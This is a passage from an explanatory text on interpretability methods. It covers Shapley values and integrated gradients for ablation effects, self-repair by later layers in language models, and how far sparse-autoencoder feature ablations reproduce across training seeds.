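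A joint ablation removes several features together, so it measures the combined effect of 3 for E and F but doesn't divide it between them. Shapley values divide it by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which one could remove the features. Removing E first has no effect, and then removing F has an effect of 3. In the other order, removing F has no effect, and then removing E has an effect of 3. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, and the two values add up to the joint effect. For P and Q, removing whichever goes first has an effect of 6 and removing the other has none, so each has a Shapley value of 3.

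Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of the features. Two features have 4 subsets, 20 have about a million, and the 300 features that might be active at one token have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The values can be estimated by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which features are ablated, but this is still slow, since 100 orders of 300 features take 30,000 reruns. Ablating every pair would take 44,850 reruns and would still miss a group of three features when any one of them is enough to produce the output.

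Integrated gradients can also divide a joint effect, using much less computation than Shapley values. It follows the joint path, which moves all the features towards zero together. With enough points along the path, it also gives 1.5 each for E and F, because the slope is 3 over half the path and zero over the rest. But the two methods would disagree if F were 3 instead of 1. The Shapley values would still be 1.5 each, while the joint path would give 0.75 to E and 2.25 to F.

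Shapley values also have a weakness as a measure of what happens in a normal run. Many of the subsets they average over leave out most of the active features, and spoofing could be severe in such runs. Single ablation stays much closer to the original activity. It correctly shows that removing E alone changes nothing, but this does not mean that E plays no part in producing the output.

### When later layers compensate

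E and F are both active in the normal run. In other cases, a later part of the model changes what it does when an earlier part is missing. Researchers call this self-repair. They first saw it on the name task in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads supplied the correct name after the experimenters removed the heads that usually did.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. They then compared the resulting fall in the top token's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to that logit if nothing else changes.

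The logit usually fell by less than the direct effect, even though the later layers also lost an input. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the earlier one was ablated. Late neuron layers, which normally lowered the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. Together, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit in the middle layers. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear relation with the direct effect explained 92 per cent of its variance.

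Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the logit rose after the ablation, even though the head's direct effect had been to raise it.

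Normalisation causes some of this compensation without any later layer replacing the head's contribution. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head adds 0.5. Removing the head reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains grows, say by 2 per cent. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. With growth of 6 per cent, it would rise to 10.07.

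Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is ablated, normalisation makes up for roughly 30 per cent of its direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream every time, mean ablation 99 per cent of the time and resampling 91 per cent. They therefore suggest either holding the normalisation divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

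This problem affects a logit difference less, because the difference is usually smaller than the logit itself. If L is 2 and the head adds 0.5, growth of 2 per cent brings the ablated value to 1.5 × 1.02 = 1.53, so L still falls by 0.47. Removing one SAE feature among hundreds also tends to change the length of the stream less than removing a head does.

Another source of self-repair is a small number of neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier parts of the model. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10 per cent of that head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons that compensated most varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

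Whether self-repair makes ablation misleading depends on how it works. Compare two cases in which a feature adds 1 to L and ablating it lowers L by 0.3:

- **Cancellation.** In the normal run, a later neuron responds to the feature by subtracting 0.7. Without the feature, the neuron subtracts nothing.
- **Backup.** In the normal run, a later head is silent. Without the feature, it adds 0.7.

Ablation gives 0.3 in both cases. With cancellation, this is the feature's net contribution to the normal run. With a backup, the feature contributed the full 1, and 0.3 is only how much the output changes when the feature is removed. Attribution also gives 0.3 for cancellation if the cancelling neuron responds in proportion to the feature. If the backup responds only when the feature is nearly gone, attribution gives 1, because a small change doesn't trigger the backup. Judged against ablation, that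 attribution would look more than three times too large, even though it correctly describes the normal run.

Cancellation appears to be common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern.

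Scaling a layer's contribution up or down changed the strength of the reversal roughly in proportion. When the researchers removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar to it, mostly in the early layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this replacement may come from an unrelated form of self-repair, and that such large changes put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

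If the next layer always removes a feature's contribution, a small ablation effect correctly measures the feature's influence on the output. The researchers suggest that layers produce several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, though they didn't test this directly. An SAE trained between the two layers would find both the features that survive and those about to be removed, which ablation can distinguish but activation can't.

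Backups are harder to find, because they do little until something else is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing a chosen set of heads and measuring how much the ablation effect of each remaining head grows. On the name task, this recovered the known backup heads. With E and F, removing E would raise F's effect from 0 to 3. But the method needs a starting set of heads, and ablating E or F alone would give no reason to include either one.

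Compensation can also run out as more heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more were removed, the backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth removal almost no suppression remained, so reducing it further could compensate for little more. The effect of ablating a head may therefore depend on how many similar heads are still in place.

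McGrath and colleagues left open whether self-repair also occurs for individual features, and all the results above concern heads or layers. If a researcher plans to remove a feature from a working model, the measured effect should include self-repair, because the later layers would respond in the same way. But ablation can understate what the feature did in the normal run. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this when the aim is only to find the important parts of a circuit, because a few parts usually have far larger effects than the rest and stand out even after partial repair.

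### Whether another SAE would give the same answer

Ablation removes a feature learned by one SAE, and another SAE may divide the same activity into different features. Researchers can test how much this matters by training several SAEs on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and often the order of the data.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE features in language models by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. They counted a feature as shared if another SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features were not shared, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

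They trace the problem to massive activations, a few extremely large values in certain coordinates at certain tokens. In the middle layers of their ten models, these values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction. An SAE can represent that direction with a single feature or with several that only partly point along it.

For example, suppose the activity is (12, 0, 0). One SAE might represent it with the decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 10:

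(6, 8, 0) + (6, −8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

Another SAE might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both SAEs reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the cosine similarity between a vector from one and a vector from the other is only 0.36. Ablating the first feature of the first SAE leaves (6, −8, 0). The second coordinate was zero in the original activity, and the later layers may respond strongly to the −8. Ablating both features leaves that coordinate at zero.

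The top-ranked features in GPT-2 fit this explanation. When Delisle and Tan subtracted only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction, they still got 97.5 per cent of the total effect. They ran the later layers on the reconstruction without the error term, but subtracting one of two cancelling contributions would also disturb the original activity.

Other measures of importance had the same problem. The table shows what percentage of each measure's top 50 features the SAEs shared. Gradient times activation is attribution with the loss as the output, summed over tokens without regard to sign.

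| Model | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 95.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 |

Integrated gradients failed a check for numerical accuracy on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so those two figures are less reliable. Still, attribution does not avoid the problem, because its top features on the Llama and Gemma models were much less reproducible than those found by ablation.

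Comparing only zero and the mean understates how much the replacement value mattered. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each positive activation with another positive value of the same feature. This raised the shared portion to 83 per cent in GPT-2, but only to 27.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. The argument for using zero has an exception when a feature has to be active to cancel another one, because its absence is not normal at the tokens where it does so.

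One simple remedy is to leave features partly aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking. This removed at most 4 per cent of the features and raised the shared portion of the top 50 to between 77.5 and 96 per cent. In GPT-2, the average effect of the top 50 also fell by 87 per cent, so the discarded features had looked far more influential than the ones that replaced them. Training the SAE on activity without the dominant direction worked about as well.

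The problem was severe for TopK SAEs, but SAEs trained with a penalty on activations shared 95 to 100 per cent of their top 50 features. The penalty favours one aligned feature over several that partly cancel, because cancelling features need larger activations. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used such a penalty, so the problem probably had little effect on their top-ranked features.

Two features with similar decoder vectors may have different effects when ablated, because they may be active at different places. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li paired features from five SAEs with their closest counterparts in the others, ablated the two features in each pair separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference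 between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

Twelve per cent of pairs passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched features with an SAE whose decoder vectors had stayed random, so the passes were not due to chance. But in two of the three settings, most ablations had no close equivalent in the other SAE.

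At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarities above 0.7. Combining several features from the second SAE to imitate the first one rarely helped. Comparing what the two features added to the activity was much more reliable, predicting the result correctly for about 99 per cent of pairs without rerunning the later layers. However, one pair consistently matched at the edited layer but not at the output.

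An ablation effect correctly measures how much the output changes when a feature's vector is subtracted from the model's activity, even if no other SAE reproduces the effect. But the result may depend on how one SAE happened to divide that activity. Before claiming that the model itself relies on a feature, a researcher can repeat the ablation with the matching feature from an SAE trained with a different random seed.
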